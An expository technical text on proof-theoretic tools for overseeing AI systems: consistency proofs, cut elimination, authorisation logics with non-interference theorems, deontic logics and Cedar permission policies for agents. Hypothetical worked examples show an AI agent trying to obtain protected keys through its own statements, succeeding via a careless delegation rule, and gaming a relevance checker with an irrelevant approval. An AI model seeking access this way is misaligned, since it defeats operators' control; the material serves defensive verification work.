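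### Consistency as a list of statements

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, thinks there is no logical barrier to self-certification. He first argued this in 2019. A revised version, *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2020), presents a consistency proof for PA that PA can formalise. His latest survey, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2026), concludes that this removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, and that the remaining problems are engineering, alignment and formal verification.

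Let C(n) be the statement that the number n does not code a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA. The usual consistency formula, Con(PA), is "for all x, C(x)". Artemov instead treats consistency as a scheme, the infinite list C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. If PA is consistent, it derives every statement on the list by calculation, but it does not derive Con(PA).

The gap exists because PA's axioms hold for the natural numbers and also for "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements besides 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these structures, an extra element satisfies the formula for "codes a derivation of 0 = 1", although no finite derivation corresponds to it. Artemov concludes that Con(PA) is a stronger requirement than Hilbert's, because Hilbert asked only about real, finite derivations.

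Artemov accepts what he calls a selector proof as a proof of the scheme. It consists of a program s, the selector, that turns any number n into a derivation of C(n), and a derivation in PA of the statement "for every x, s(x) is a derivation of C(x)". Artemov (2024) points out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that mathematicians already argue this way. For example, complete induction is the principle that if A holds for a number whenever it holds for all smaller ones, then A holds for every number. No single formula of PA expresses this for all A, so the textbook proof shows how to derive it for any given A. If such proofs don't count, then PA does not prove complete induction either.

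The consistency proof adapts the easiest argument for PA, that every line of a derivation is true and 0 = 1 is false. PA can't express this directly, because Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines truth for all formulas of arithmetic. But for each n there is a formula Trₙ that defines truth for formulas with at most n alternations of "for all" and "there is". Given a derivation D, the selector works as follows:

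1. It finds an n large enough for every formula in D.
2. It goes through D line by line and derives that each formula satisfies Trₙ. The axioms satisfy it and the rules preserve it.
3. It derives that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Trₙ.
4. It concludes that 0 = 1 is not a line of D.

For instance, if D infers 5 + 0 = 5 from ∀x (x + 0 = x), Tr₁ is enough. The selector derives that both formulas satisfy Tr₁ and that 0 = 1 does not. A derivation whose formulas have ten quantifier alternations needs Tr₁₀ and induction on more complicated formulas. PA can show that the program succeeds for every D.

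This is consistent with Gödel's theorem because n grows. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a selector proof compact if all the derivations it produces use axioms from one finite part of PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, showed that a compact proof of the scheme would yield a derivation of Con(PA). PA proves that any fixed finite part of its axioms derives C(x) only when C(x) is true, so if PA also proved that one such part derives C(x) for every x, it would prove that C(x) is true for every x. Gödel's theorem therefore rules out only the compact proofs.

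Gadsby notes that PA has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, although it cannot derive the general statement. He also relates selector proofs to the infinite derivations that Schütte used. PA derives "for all x, A(x)" when it can verify a cut-free infinite derivation whose height is below some ordinal less than ε₀, and it has a selector proof when it can verify one of height at most ε₀. Grobner's *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) extends Artemov's construction to the set theory ZF. Its selector collects the finitely many axioms that D uses and derives in ZF that they are consistent.

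### Whether the list is enough

A selector proof adds nothing to our knowledge of a particular derivation, because anyone who has the derivation can check whether its last line is 0 = 1. A certificate has to cover derivations that nobody has written yet, so its value lies in the general claim.

The selector proof does not establish that claim. If some number k coded a derivation of 0 = 1, PA would derive every statement, including the false statement C(k), so s(k) could still be a correct derivation of C(k). The selector can therefore succeed on every input even if PA is inconsistent. Concluding that C(k) is true because PA derives it requires already trusting PA.

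This point matters for how Artemov uses the result. Suppose PA derives that a monitor gives the right answer on every input, and an overseer wants to know that it does so on input n. If the monitor failed on n, PA would be inconsistent, by Hilbert's argument about false sums. Artemov says that the selector proof rules this out, so the overseer needs no outside theory. But the selector would produce its derivations even if PA were inconsistent. Anton Freund had made a related objection on a mailing list in March 2019. Con(PA) lets one infer that a universal statement derived in PA is true, provided each case can be checked by calculation, but Artemov's instances don't allow this inference. In his reply, *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2019), Artemov called the mathematics correct but "not quite relevant", because Hilbert had asked only about consistency. An overseer still needs the inference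 that Freund described.

Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, showed that the formal statement holds even for inconsistent theories. For any theory T that contains a minimum of arithmetic, and any number n, T derives the statement that n does not code a contradiction in T. If T is inconsistent, it derives every statement. If T is consistent, the statement about n is true and T derives it by calculation. A small part of PA can carry out this argument for every such T, even for PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

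Artemov answered that Heck was attacking a technical notion that Artemov himself had rejected, and Heck replied that Artemov's proof is an informal version of that notion. Artemov's papers do exclude selectors that work by explosion. He describes one that checks whether x codes a contradiction and, if it does, derives C(x) from that contradiction. He accepts this as a proof of the scheme but not of consistency, because it gives no reason why x should not contain a contradiction. In his view, a real consistency proof needs both an informal mathematical argument that would fail if PA were inconsistent and a formalisation showing that the argument uses nothing beyond PA.

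This is the best reply available, but it relies on the informal argument rather than the formal object. The formal part of the preferred construction also works for inconsistent theories, since Artemov extends it to every theory T that contains PA and it does not use the consistency of T. For example, let T be PA with the axiom 0 = 1, and let D be the single line 0 = 1. T derives 0 = 1, so it derives that this formula satisfies Tr₁. T also derives that 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr₁, and from this it derives that 0 = 1 is not in D, even though it is the only line of D. PA can verify that the selector for T always produces such a derivation, so a program that checked only the formal certificate would accept it for an inconsistent theory. Artemov grants that such a proof is worth no more than one's prior trust in T.

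The informal argument convinces a reader who accepts what PA derives about Trₙ for every n, and so accepts induction on formulas with any number of quantifiers. That reader already accepts nearly everything in the easiest consistency proof, which starts from the claim that PA's axioms are true. Someone who doubts that complicated formulas have definite truth values can still learn something from Gentzen's proof, but little from the informal argument.

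Artemov also argues that the scheme can be justified within PA as the right expression of consistency. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (Artemov 2025) formalises a proof that PA is consistent exactly when every statement in the scheme holds. But PA proves that the paper's formula for "every statement in the scheme holds" is equivalent to Con(PA). So although PA derives each statement in the scheme, by Gödel's theorem it cannot derive that they all hold.

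Not every objection succeeds. Timothy Chow argued in the same mailing-list discussion that, if provability of each instance is enough, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) would make the conjecture finitarily provable, since each instance is a short calculation. Heck pointed out that Artemov also requires PA to derive that it derives all the instances. The truth of a conjecture doesn't guarantee that. Some logicians side with Artemov. *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (Cheng 2020), a survey, says that his work vindicates Hilbert's programme to some extent.

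Gadsby does not take a side, but a result he credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović probably best explains how much a selector proof establishes. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W). If W is PA, this implication is Con(PA) → Con(PA), which is true of any theory and gives no information. For other theories, it is an ordinary relative consistency result.

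Selector proofs could help with successors. If the successor reasons in W and PA has a selector proof for W, the overseer can allow the change without risking a new contradiction. PA has selector proofs for some theories slightly stronger than itself, but not for PA with Con(PA) as an axiom, as Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire observed independently. A selector proof doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle either, because a consistent successor may still derive safe(keys) when releasing the keys would do harm.

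If a checker accepts only derivations of length at most n, it is enough to know that PA has no derivation of a contradiction within that length. Grobner recalls Pudlák's result that PA can derive this statement, and that the length of the derivation grows only polynomially with n. But an assessor who doubts PA gains no assurance from a derivation in PA.

### Willard's self-verifying systems

Dan Willard, a logician and computer scientist at the University at Albany, keeps the general consistency formula and weakens the arithmetic. From the 1990s he built systems that derive their own consistency, many of which he describes in *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001). They derive it in one line, because it is an axiom. The axiom refers to itself and says, roughly, that no contradiction has a tableau derivation from the other axioms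 together with this one. (Tableaux are the cut-free method that Boolos compared with natural deduction.)

Anyone can add to a system an axiom stating that the system, with the axiom included, is consistent. In a system like PA, this produces a contradiction, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Willard proved that certain weaker systems remain consistent with such an axiom. The reason to believe the axiom is his proof, an ordinary mathematical argument made outside those systems.

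The main thing Willard's systems can't derive is that every two numbers have a product, though they can express the statement that x times y is z. They use functions such as subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than the numbers they start from, though some versions also include addition. Multiplication makes numbers grow much faster than addition does. Starting from 2, thirty doublings give a 10-digit number, while thirty squarings give one with about 323 million digits. Gödel's argument requires codes for derivations that are much larger than the codes it starts with, and without multiplication a system may be unable to derive that those larger codes exist.

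These systems are stronger than this suggests. Willard can add axioms that let them prove every theorem of PA of the form "for all x, A(x)" where a bounded calculation settles each case. But an overseer can't use them to reason freely about fast-growing computations, and analysing a monitoring program would soon require products and powers that the systems don't provide.

The other loss is that the consistency axiom covers only derivations without cuts. Robert Solovay extended work by Pudlák to show that, for ordinary derivations, which use modus ponens without restriction, Gödel's theorem applies even to much weaker systems of arithmetic, which need only derive that every number has a successor. Willard also has systems that verify their consistency for ordinary derivations, but they cannot derive that every number has a successor.

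### Why cut-free consistency can be weaker

The Hauptsatz implies that any contradiction derivable with cuts is also derivable without them. Consistency and cut-free consistency are therefore equivalent, and any theory that can prove the Hauptsatz, such as PRA or PA, can also prove this equivalence.

A weak theory may prove that a system has no cut-free derivation of a contradiction and still be unable to prove the system consistent, because removing cuts can enlarge a derivation by a tower of exponentials. Elementary arithmetic (EA) proves that 2^x exists for every x, but not that towers of every height exist. If a contradiction had a derivation with cuts, EA could not conclude that a cut-free one exists. This happens even for Robinson arithmetic, which has a few axioms for addition and multiplication and no induction. EA proves that Robinson arithmetic has no cut-free derivation of a contradiction,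 but Alex Wilkie and Jeff Paris showed in 1987 that EA does not prove Robinson arithmetic consistent.

The same gap appears in the proof of Löb's theorem. Freund notes that the condition □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is easy to establish for ordinary derivations, because a single cut joins a derivation of A → B to one of A. If □A means that A has a *cut-free* derivation, the system must also prove that this cut can always be removed. If it can't, lines 3 and 4 of the proof may fail, and Gödel's theorem no longer follows by this route. A different proof may still work, since Willard proved versions of the theorem for cut-free derivations in systems that have multiplication.

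A checker for an AI agent's reasoning would almost certainly accept modus ponens and lemmas, because cut-free derivations can be too long to write out. A certificate of cut-free consistency would then cover only some of the derivations the checker accepts. To extend it to the rest, the assessor needs the Hauptsatz, and therefore needs a theory that can prove that towers of exponentials exist. PRA can prove this, but Willard's systems are too weak to.

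## Proving that particular conclusions cannot be derived

A consistent system can still derive false or unwanted conclusions. If PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. In the file store, the axiom ∀f release(f) would open every file, but it is consistent because it is true if "release" holds of everything. An overseer therefore usually needs a proof that a particular conclusion, such as release(keys), has no derivation.

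For a policy as small as the file store's, the interpretation we used to prove it consistent is enough to show that release(keys) cannot be derived, because it makes the axioms true and release(keys) false. But this argument covers only one fixed list of axioms. If an agent can add its own statements, the overseer wants to know that release(keys) stays underivable whatever the agent adds.

Cut elimination helps because it limits what a derivation can contain. If release(keys) could be derived from the policy and the agent's statements, it would have a cut-free derivation, built only from parts of those formulas and of the conclusion. One can often show that none of the possible last steps works.

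### Where to put the policy

The Hauptsatz covers derivations that start from logical axioms, A ⊢ A. A policy adds its own axioms, and some conclusions may then be derivable only with cuts. Negri and von Plato (1998), in *Cut Elimination in the Presence of Axioms*, repeat an example of Girard's with the axioms ⊢ A and ⊢ A → B. Two cuts derive ⊢ B, which has no cut-free derivation. The release of the minutes has this form, with approved(minutes) as A and release(minutes) as B.

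One remedy, which Gentzen used, is to keep the policy on the left of ⊢ as a list of assumptions. Every derivation then starts from logical axioms, and the Hauptsatz applies. The drawback is that results about pure logic are no longer enough to determine whether a conclusion can be derived, because that now depends on the policy.

Negri and von Plato's own remedy is to turn each axiom into a rule of inference:

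| Axiom | Rule |
|---|---|
| P | from P, Γ ⊢ Δ, infer Γ ⊢ Δ |
| P → Q | from Q, P, Γ ⊢ Δ, infer P, Γ ⊢ Δ |
| ¬(P ∧ Q) | P, Q, Γ ⊢ Δ holds outright |

Here P and Q are atomic formulas, such as approved(minutes). The last row covers prohibitions, since personal(f) → ¬release(f) is equivalent to ¬(personal(f) ∧ release(f)). Leaving out spare assumptions, the release of the minutes becomes:

1. release(minutes) ⊢ release(minutes), a logical axiom
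2. approved(minutes) ⊢ release(minutes), by the rule for approved(f) → release(f)
3. ⊢ release(minutes), by the rule for the fact approved(minutes)

Cuts can still be removed because the new rules act only on atomic formulas on the left of ⊢. The main case in the proof of the Hauptsatz is a cut on a formula that rules have introduced on both sides. This case never arises for an atomic formula, because no rule introduces one on the right. A cut on an atomic formula can therefore always be moved up through the derivation of its left premise until it reaches an axiom and disappears.

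The subformula property holds in a weaker form, in which every formula in a cut-free derivation is either atomic or part of the last line. So if we read a derivation upwards from ⊢ release(keys), its rules can only add atomic formulas on the left. The two facts add approved(minutes) and personal(payroll), the permission rule adds release(minutes), and nothing else can be added. To finish, the derivation would need either release(keys) on the left or a file that is both personal and released. It has neither, so release(keys) cannot be derived.

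If the clerk enters approved(payroll), the permission rule adds release(payroll) next to personal(payroll). The prohibition then completes the derivation whatever is on the right of ⊢, which is explosion again. A policy with only facts and permissions of this form cannot contradict itself, because only a prohibition can complete a derivation of the empty sequent.

In classical logic this method works for every axiom without quantifiers, but in constructive logic it fails for some, such as those of the form (P → Q) → R.

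### Adding rules without adding conclusions

An overseer may also want to extend the calculus, perhaps with a connective for a new kind of permission, and needs to know that every sequent the extended calculus derives in the old vocabulary was already derivable without the new rules. An extension with this property is called conservative.

Arthur Prior's connective "tonk" is the standard example of rules that fail this test. *Proof theory and meaning* (Restall, 2007) uses it to ask when rules can define a logical symbol. The rules for tonk let us infer "p tonk q" from p, as with "or", and q from "p tonk q", as with "and". Together they lead from any p to any q. In the file store, approved(minutes) would yield "approved(minutes) tonk release(keys)", which would yield release(keys). Nuel Belnap replied to Prior that we introduce a connective against the background of inferences we already accept,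 so its rules must be conservative over them.

In sequent form, tonk's right rule infers Γ ⊢ Δ, A tonk B from Γ ⊢ Δ, A, and its left rule infers A tonk B, Γ ⊢ Δ from B, Γ ⊢ Δ. Each rule keeps its premise's formulas as parts of its conclusion, so cut-free derivations still have the subformula property. But a cut between p ⊢ p tonk q and p tonk q ⊢ q gives p ⊢ q. We cannot replace this cut with a smaller one, because the left-hand derivation proves p and the right-hand one assumes q. With a conjunction, the right-hand derivation can assume only what the left-hand one has proved.

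A proof of cut elimination for the extended calculus excludes such mismatches. If a sequent does not contain the new connective, then by the subformula property a cut-free derivation of it never uses the connective's rules, so the old rules are enough to derive it. Someone who reads the rules one at a time could find each reasonable and miss how two of them combine.

Restall also shows that conservativity depends on the system one starts from. Some logics count only the premises that a derivation uses, so q follows from q but not from p and q together. Adding the usual natural-deduction rules for "and" makes q derivable from both, because one can form p∧q and then extract q. If a checker accepts a release only when its derivation uses the reviewer's approval, an agent could pass the test by conjoining an irrelevant approval with the premise it relies on and then extracting that premise. Normalising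 the derivation would remove this detour and show that the approval was not needed.

### Statements by different parties

So far, every formula in the policy has counted as true. But real requests rely on statements by several parties, and the owner of a file trusts them to different degrees. Authorisation logics therefore have formulas of the form "K says A", where K is a principal (a person, organisation, program or key that can make statements).

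In Appel and Felten's proof-carrying authentication, signing a formula with a key counts as saying it. In their example, Alice wants to read a file on Bob's server, and Charlie is a certification authority. Alice's proof has five premises. Three come from Bob's policy: Charlie is trusted to say who owns which key, a particular key is Charlie's, and Alice "controls" reading the file, meaning that reading it is allowed if she says it is. The other two are signatures, Charlie's on a certificate for Alice's key and Alice's on her request.

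Appel and Felten used higher-order logic, which let users define notions such as "controls" and prove lemmas about them, so servers did not have to trust new rules for each application. They acknowledged that proving that Alice cannot access a certain file would be easier in a simpler, decidable logic.

Garg and Pfenning, in *Non-Interference in Constructive Authorization Logic* (2006), put such proofs first. They objected that the calculi for Appel and Felten's logic lack the subformula property, which makes policies extremely difficult to analyse. Their own logic is constructive, and besides ordinary conclusions it has conclusions of the form "K affirms A". Three rules govern statements:

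| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | Γ ⊢ A | Γ ⊢ K affirms A |
| says-right | Γ ⊢ K affirms A | Γ ⊢ K says A |
| says-left | A, Γ ⊢ K affirms C | K says A, Γ ⊢ K affirms C |

Under the first two rules, every principal says whatever is true. The third rule lets a derivation treat A as true because K said it, but only while deriving something that K affirms. The logic therefore does not derive either A or "L says A" from "K says A". The system as a whole stays consistent even if K says a contradiction.

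The choice of constructive logic matters because Garg and Pfenning wanted proofs of access to contain direct evidence. Martín Abadi had pointed out that if every principal says every true statement, then in classical logic "K says A" implies that either A is true or K says B, for any B. A derivation of this disjunction need not provide evidence for either half, and the disjunction cannot be derived in Garg and Pfenning's logic.

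### The file release, step by step

Suppose the file store has three principals. The operator owns the store, the reviewer approves files, and the model is the AI agent that requests them. The store releases a file f when it receives a derivation of "operator says release(f)". The policy has two rules, both stated by the operator:

- operator says R1, where R1 is ∀f (approved(f) → release(f))
- operator says R2, where R2 is ∀f ((reviewer says approved(f)) → approved(f))

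R2 lets us accept the reviewer's statements about approvals. The reviewer has signed one statement, "reviewer says approved(minutes)". The derivation below also uses the left rule for implication, which infers A → B, Γ ⊢ C from Γ ⊢ A and B, Γ ⊢ C.

1. approved(minutes) ⊢ approved(minutes), an axiom
2. approved(minutes) ⊢ reviewer affirms approved(minutes), by affirmation
3. reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ reviewer affirms approved(minutes), by says-left
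4. reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ reviewer says approved(minutes), by says-right
5. R2, reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ approved(minutes), from lines 4 and 1 by →-left and ∀-left
6. release(minutes) ⊢ release(minutes), an axiom
7. release(minutes) ⊢ operator affirms release(minutes), by affirmation
8. R1, R2, reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ operator affirms release(minutes), from lines 5 and 7 by →-left and ∀-left
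9. operator says R1, operator says R2, reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ operator affirms release(minutes), by says-left twice
10. operator says R1, operator says R2, reviewer says approved(minutes) ⊢ operator says release(minutes), by says-right

Now suppose that the model tries to obtain the keys and can add any statements of its own to the assumptions. It might say approved(keys), release(keys), or that the reviewer has approved the keys. Its strongest possible statement is a contradiction, written ⊥, because "model says ⊥" yields "model says B" for every B. So if the release cannot be derived with "model says ⊥" among the assumptions, adding any combination of the model's statements will not make it derivable.

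We can look for a cut-free derivation by working upwards from "operator says release(keys)":

1. Every assumption has the form "K says A", and says-left applies only when the conclusion is something that K affirms. The last step must therefore be says-right, from "operator affirms release(keys)".
2. At this point says-left can open the operator's two statements, which puts R1 and R2 on the left. It cannot open the reviewer's statement or the model's.
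3. The only source of release(keys) is R1 with keys for f, which requires approved(keys).
4. The only source of approved(keys) is R2 with keys for f, which requires "reviewer says approved(keys)".
5. To derive that, we must derive "reviewer affirms approved(keys)". Now says-left can open the reviewer's statement, but this yields only approved(minutes). The remaining option is to derive approved(keys) itself, which leads back to step 4.

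Using R1 and R2 for the minutes adds nothing about the keys. Each return to step 4 requires a smaller derivation inside the previous one, and a finite derivation can contain only finitely many of these. So "operator says release(keys)" has no derivation. The search never used the model's contradiction, because it never reached a conclusion of the form "model affirms C".

### The non-interference theorem

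Garg and Pfenning prove a general version of this last observation, which they call the first non-interference property. Let Γ be a list of assumptions and γ a conclusion, and suppose that:

- the principal K does not occur free in Γ or γ
- the sequent Γ ⊢ γ has no negative subformula that begins with "for all principals"

Then Γ, K says B ⊢ γ is derivable if and only if Γ ⊢ γ is. A formula is "negative" if a cut-free derivation could use it as an assumption. Without the second condition, the operator could adopt the rule "for every principal k, if k says approved(f), then approved(f)" and so trust the model without naming it.

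One direction is easy, since adding an assumption never invalidates a derivation. We prove the other by induction on cut-free derivations. A derivation can use the assumption "K says B" only by applying says-left, which requires a conclusion of the form "K affirms C". In a cut-free derivation, such a conclusion would have to come from a part of Γ or γ, where K does not occur, or from B, which is unavailable until says-left is applied. The derivation therefore never uses "K says B", so we can delete that assumption.

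The induction would fail if the calculus allowed cuts, because a derivation could then use a lemma about what K affirms. Garg and Pfenning therefore leave cut out and prove that adding it would not make anything new derivable, by induction on the cut formula and on the two derivations that the cut would join. The theorem also covers a second kind of cut, which joins a derivation of "K affirms A" to one that derives "K affirms C" from A. They formalised the proof in Twelf, a proof assistant.

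The property shows only that the model's statements make no difference. It would still hold if the operator's own rules released the keys. Proving that the keys are not released also requires the case analysis of the policy.

Suppose next that the reviewer is short of time and signs a delegation rule: "reviewer says D", where D is ∀f ((model says approved(f)) → approved(f)). If the model says approved(keys), the search no longer fails at step 5, since says-left can now open the reviewer's new statement:

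1. model says approved(keys) ⊢ model says approved(keys), derived like line 4 of the first derivation
2. approved(keys) ⊢ reviewer affirms approved(keys), by affirmation from an axiom
3. D, model says approved(keys) ⊢ reviewer affirms approved(keys), from lines 1 and 2 by →-left and ∀-left
4. reviewer says D, model says approved(keys) ⊢ reviewer affirms approved(keys), by says-left
5. reviewer says D, model says approved(keys) ⊢ reviewer says approved(keys), by says-right

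This replaces line 4 in the derivation for the minutes. The remaining lines are the same, with "keys" in place of "minutes", and end in "operator says release(keys)". The operator's rules have not changed and still do not mention the model. R2 accepts any approval from the reviewer, however it was produced, so the operator's certificate has to cover everything the reviewer may sign.

A contradiction from the reviewer would have the same effect, because "reviewer says ⊥" yields "reviewer says approved(keys)". The logic confines explosion to the principal who asserted the contradiction and to anyone who trusts that principal.

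### Which statements can reach a conclusion

Once the policy mentions the model, the first property no longer applies, even if the delegation is harmless. Garg and Pfenning's second property is more fine-grained. It uses affirmation flow, their term for how a statement about one predicate might lead to a statement about another. In the policy with the delegation rule, the model's "approved" can lead to the reviewer's "approved", then the operator's "approved", and then the operator's "release". If no such chain connects a statement to the conclusion, deleting the statement does not affect whether the conclusion is derivable.

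Suppose the reviewer had instead delegated only virus scanning, with the rule ∀f ((model says scanned(f)) → scanned(f)). The model's statements can then influence what the reviewer says about scans, but no path leads from "scanned" to "approved", so nothing the model says, even a contradiction, can affect a release.

An algorithm can always decide whether a path exists. The analysis requires that the policy never has to create new principals, which Garg and Pfenning did not regard as a serious restriction in practice. The analysis never misses a real influence, but it can report false ones because it ignores which file a statement is about. For example, if the reviewer let the model approve only the minutes, the analysis would report a possible influence on release(keys), although a case analysis rules it out.

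One of Garg and Pfenning's examples concerns four hospitals. Hospital A lets physicians read their patients' records and trusts other hospitals on who is whose physician. It accepts hospital B as a hospital because two hospitals it already knows vouch for B. B's statement that Alice is Peter's physician therefore gives Alice access to Peter's records at A. But if B says only that Alice may read them, A's decision does not change. An assessor who asked only whether A trusts B would miss this difference.

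Garg and Pfenning deliberately left negation and general delegation out of their policies. They advise against negation because a policy that grants access when some fact does *not* hold may grant it merely because nobody found the fact on a remote machine. General delegation, such as Appel and Felten's "speaksfor" operator, lets one principal make any statement on another's behalf. It covers every predicate, including ones the delegating principal has never heard of.

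In *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020), Hirsch, Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues extended this approach to a logic with all the first-order connectives, including "or" and "there is". They proved non-interference and again showed that every derivation has a cut-free counterpart. Their guarantee also covers the flow of information, so it applies to who may learn a fact as well as to whose statements are trusted.

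*Overlaying Governance* (2026) adapts delegation to AI agents. It allows delegations that hold only under certain conditions, that agents can pass on only a fixed number of times, or that need several principals to agree. The last kind would have prevented the release of the keys if the reviewer had required a second person to confirm the model's approvals. The paper represents delegations as a graph that can change while the agent runs, and the system checks each request against the current graph. A non-interference proof for one version of the policy would therefore not cover delegations added later.

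### What an agent ought to do

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, can express what an agent must do, which a permission policy does not state. Several versions of it have cut-free calculi. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) treats logics with operators for "agent i sees to it that A" and "agent i ought to see to it that A". Because a cut-free derivation contains only parts of its conclusion, a program can search for one by applying the rules backwards. If the search fails, it produces a counter-model, a finite set of situations in which the conclusion is false. The program also has to detect loops, because otherwise the search can run forever, as Lyon and van Berkel show with a short formula about two agents.

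In the main example, Yara has promised to return a hammer before noon, and walking would get her there in time. The search finds no derivation of an obligation to walk, and the counter-model includes a situation where she arrives in time another way. If walking is the only way to arrive in time, the obligation can be derived.

The same search can check whether a choice complies with an agent's obligations. A choice complies if no obligation against it can be derived from the known obligations and facts. In the example, taking the car complies with Yara's promise because no premise connects the car with her time of arrival. Even if the car would make her late, the search would give the same answer until someone added that fact. A missing fact can therefore make a choice look acceptable, whereas in the file store a missing approval keeps a file closed.

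Obligations can also conflict. If Yara has promised to collect a parcel as well and cannot do both, the calculus derives a contradiction. This reveals the conflict, but the agent still has to decide what to do. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A logic for default deontic reasoning*, attach to each sequent a record of what its assumptions should and should not entail, so that a norm applies only under the right conditions. They prove that derivations still do not need non-analytic cuts, in which the cut formula is not part of the conclusion. Orlandelli (2019), in *Sequent Calculi and Interpolation for Non-Normal Modal and Deontic Logics*, gives cut-free calculi for weaker logics of obligation. In these calculi, the size of the conclusion limits the height of every derivation, so a search needs only a moderate amount of memory.

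These are mostly methods and worked examples. Lyon and van Berkel have autonomous agents in mind, but they leave writing theorem provers based on their algorithm to future work. They also doubt that such methods suit decisions an agent must make quickly.

### Permission policies for today's agents

Commercial systems that check AI agents' permissions use a different method. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that intercepts an agent's calls to its tools and checks each call against policies written in Cedar, an open-source language. *AutoCedar* (2026) describes a Cedar policy as a set of "permit" and "forbid" rules about who may do what to which resource, with optional conditions. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does.

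In Cedar, the file store's two axioms would become a "permit" rule for approved files and a "forbid" rule for personal ones. If a clerk marks the payroll as approved, Cedar still does not release it, because "forbid" overrides "permit". In the same case, the classical version of the policy became inconsistent, so every conclusion could be derived from it. Cedar avoids this because a "forbid" rule withdraws a permission, whereas a new axiom in an ordinary logic can only add conclusions.

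AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes what an automatic analysis can find in a set of policies:

- A rule that permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both "Gold" and "Platinum" can never allow anything.
- A rule that permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100 allows every discount.
- A rule that forbids refunds below $500 for gold customers cancels one that permits them below $100.

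The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy, and in one example it shows that an edit made the policy more permissive. The policy's author added a condition to an exception. This narrowed the exception, so the policy permitted more requests, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. The new version allows an order for 73 items of a limited edition, which the old version blocked.

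To show that a policy never allows a certain kind of request, Cedar's analysis translates the policy into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when such a request exists. It then gives the formula to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If there are none, the policy allows no such request, and if there are, the solver's answer is a concrete counterexample. These guarantees do not come from cut elimination, because Cedar evaluates each request directly, with no loops and no derivations supplied by the agent, so there are no lemmas to remove.

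The translation must also be proved correct. Torlak (2026) warns that small mistakes in it can silently invalidate an analysis and are hard to catch by testing. *SymCert* presents a framework for building analyses with correctness proofs in Lean. Cedar's Lean documentation includes two theorems about checking that two policies never match the same request. If the formulas for this check are unsatisfiable, no request matches both policies, and if they are satisfiable, some request does. An assessor must also be able to rely on an unsatisfiable result from the solver.

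For a fixed policy and a request with known fields, this method is probably more practical than analysing derivations by hand. Proofs in Garg and Pfenning's style are more useful when several parties can add statements that build on one another, as the reviewer and the model did. AI agents raise that problem too. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) stress that a document an agent reads may inform its decisions without giving it any authority. Likewise, in the logic, "K says A" does not yield A. They also recommend evaluating which unauthorised effects a system still allows, as well as what an agent was observed to do. A test run can only show that the model did not obtain the keys on that occasion.

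The delegation problem can reappear inside a single Cedar rule. Some fields in a request come from a signed token that the model cannot alter, and others come from the model's tool call. A rule that permits a release when the tool call contains "approved: true" amounts to the reviewer's delegation rule. It would pass the checks for rules that allow everything or nothing, since it does neither. A solver could detect it by searching for two requests that differ only in the fields the model supplies but receive different decisions. If no such pair exists, the model's statements have no influence on the decision. This establishes non-interference without cut elimination. If a pair does exist, someone still has to judge whether that influence is acceptable. A refund limit, for example, must depend on the amount in the model's request.

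## Proving the consistency of Lean's logic

Lean's logic is far richer than the file store's policy, which is small enough to analyse rule by rule. AI systems now write a great deal of mathematics in Lean. According to Xena, around 45% of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. That code is evidence for the theorems only if Lean's logic is consistent.

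The known consistency proofs for Lean's logic interpret its types as sets. This requires much stronger assumptions than Gentzen's approach, which reduces derivations to a form that cannot end in a contradiction, but Gentzen's approach does not work for Lean.

### Types, terms and the empty type

Lean's logic is a dependent type theory, which is a programming language whose types can mention values. Every term has a type. For example, 3 has type Nat, and a function that doubles numbers has type Nat → Nat. A function's result type can depend on its argument, as when a function takes a number n and returns a list of exactly n numbers.

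In the Curry–Howard correspondence, propositions are types and derivations are terms. Dependent functions extend the correspondence to statements of the form "for all". For example, a term of type ∀ n : Nat, 0 + n = n is a function that takes any natural number n and returns a derivation of 0 + n = n.

According to Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, universes, dependent function types and inductive types are enough to build everything else. A universe is a type whose terms are types. Prop contains the propositions, Type 0 contains Nat and other ordinary data types, Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on without end. To define an inductive type, one lists the ways to construct its terms. Nat has two, zero and successor. The type False has none, so it is empty. A term of type False would be a proof of a contradiction, so Lean is consistent if no such term can be built without assumptions.

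The kernel also has to compute, because it must accept a list of length 2 + 2 wherever a list of length 4 is required. It does this by computing both lengths and comparing them. Terms that agree in this way are definitionally equal, and much of the work of checking a derivation is deciding such equalities.

Prop is impredicative, which means that a proposition can begin with "for all propositions A" and so quantify over a collection that includes itself. It is also proof-irrelevant, which means that any two proofs of the same proposition are definitionally equal. Lean adds three axioms. Propositional extensionality makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, and the other two axioms concern quotients and choice.

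### Consistency by normalisation in System F

System F is a much smaller language with the same impredicativity. Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds introduced it independently in the early 1970s. Its types are variables such as X, function types A → B, and types of the form ∀X. A. The identity function that works for every type has type ∀X. X → X. The type ∀X. X represents a contradiction, because a term of that type would yield a term of every type.

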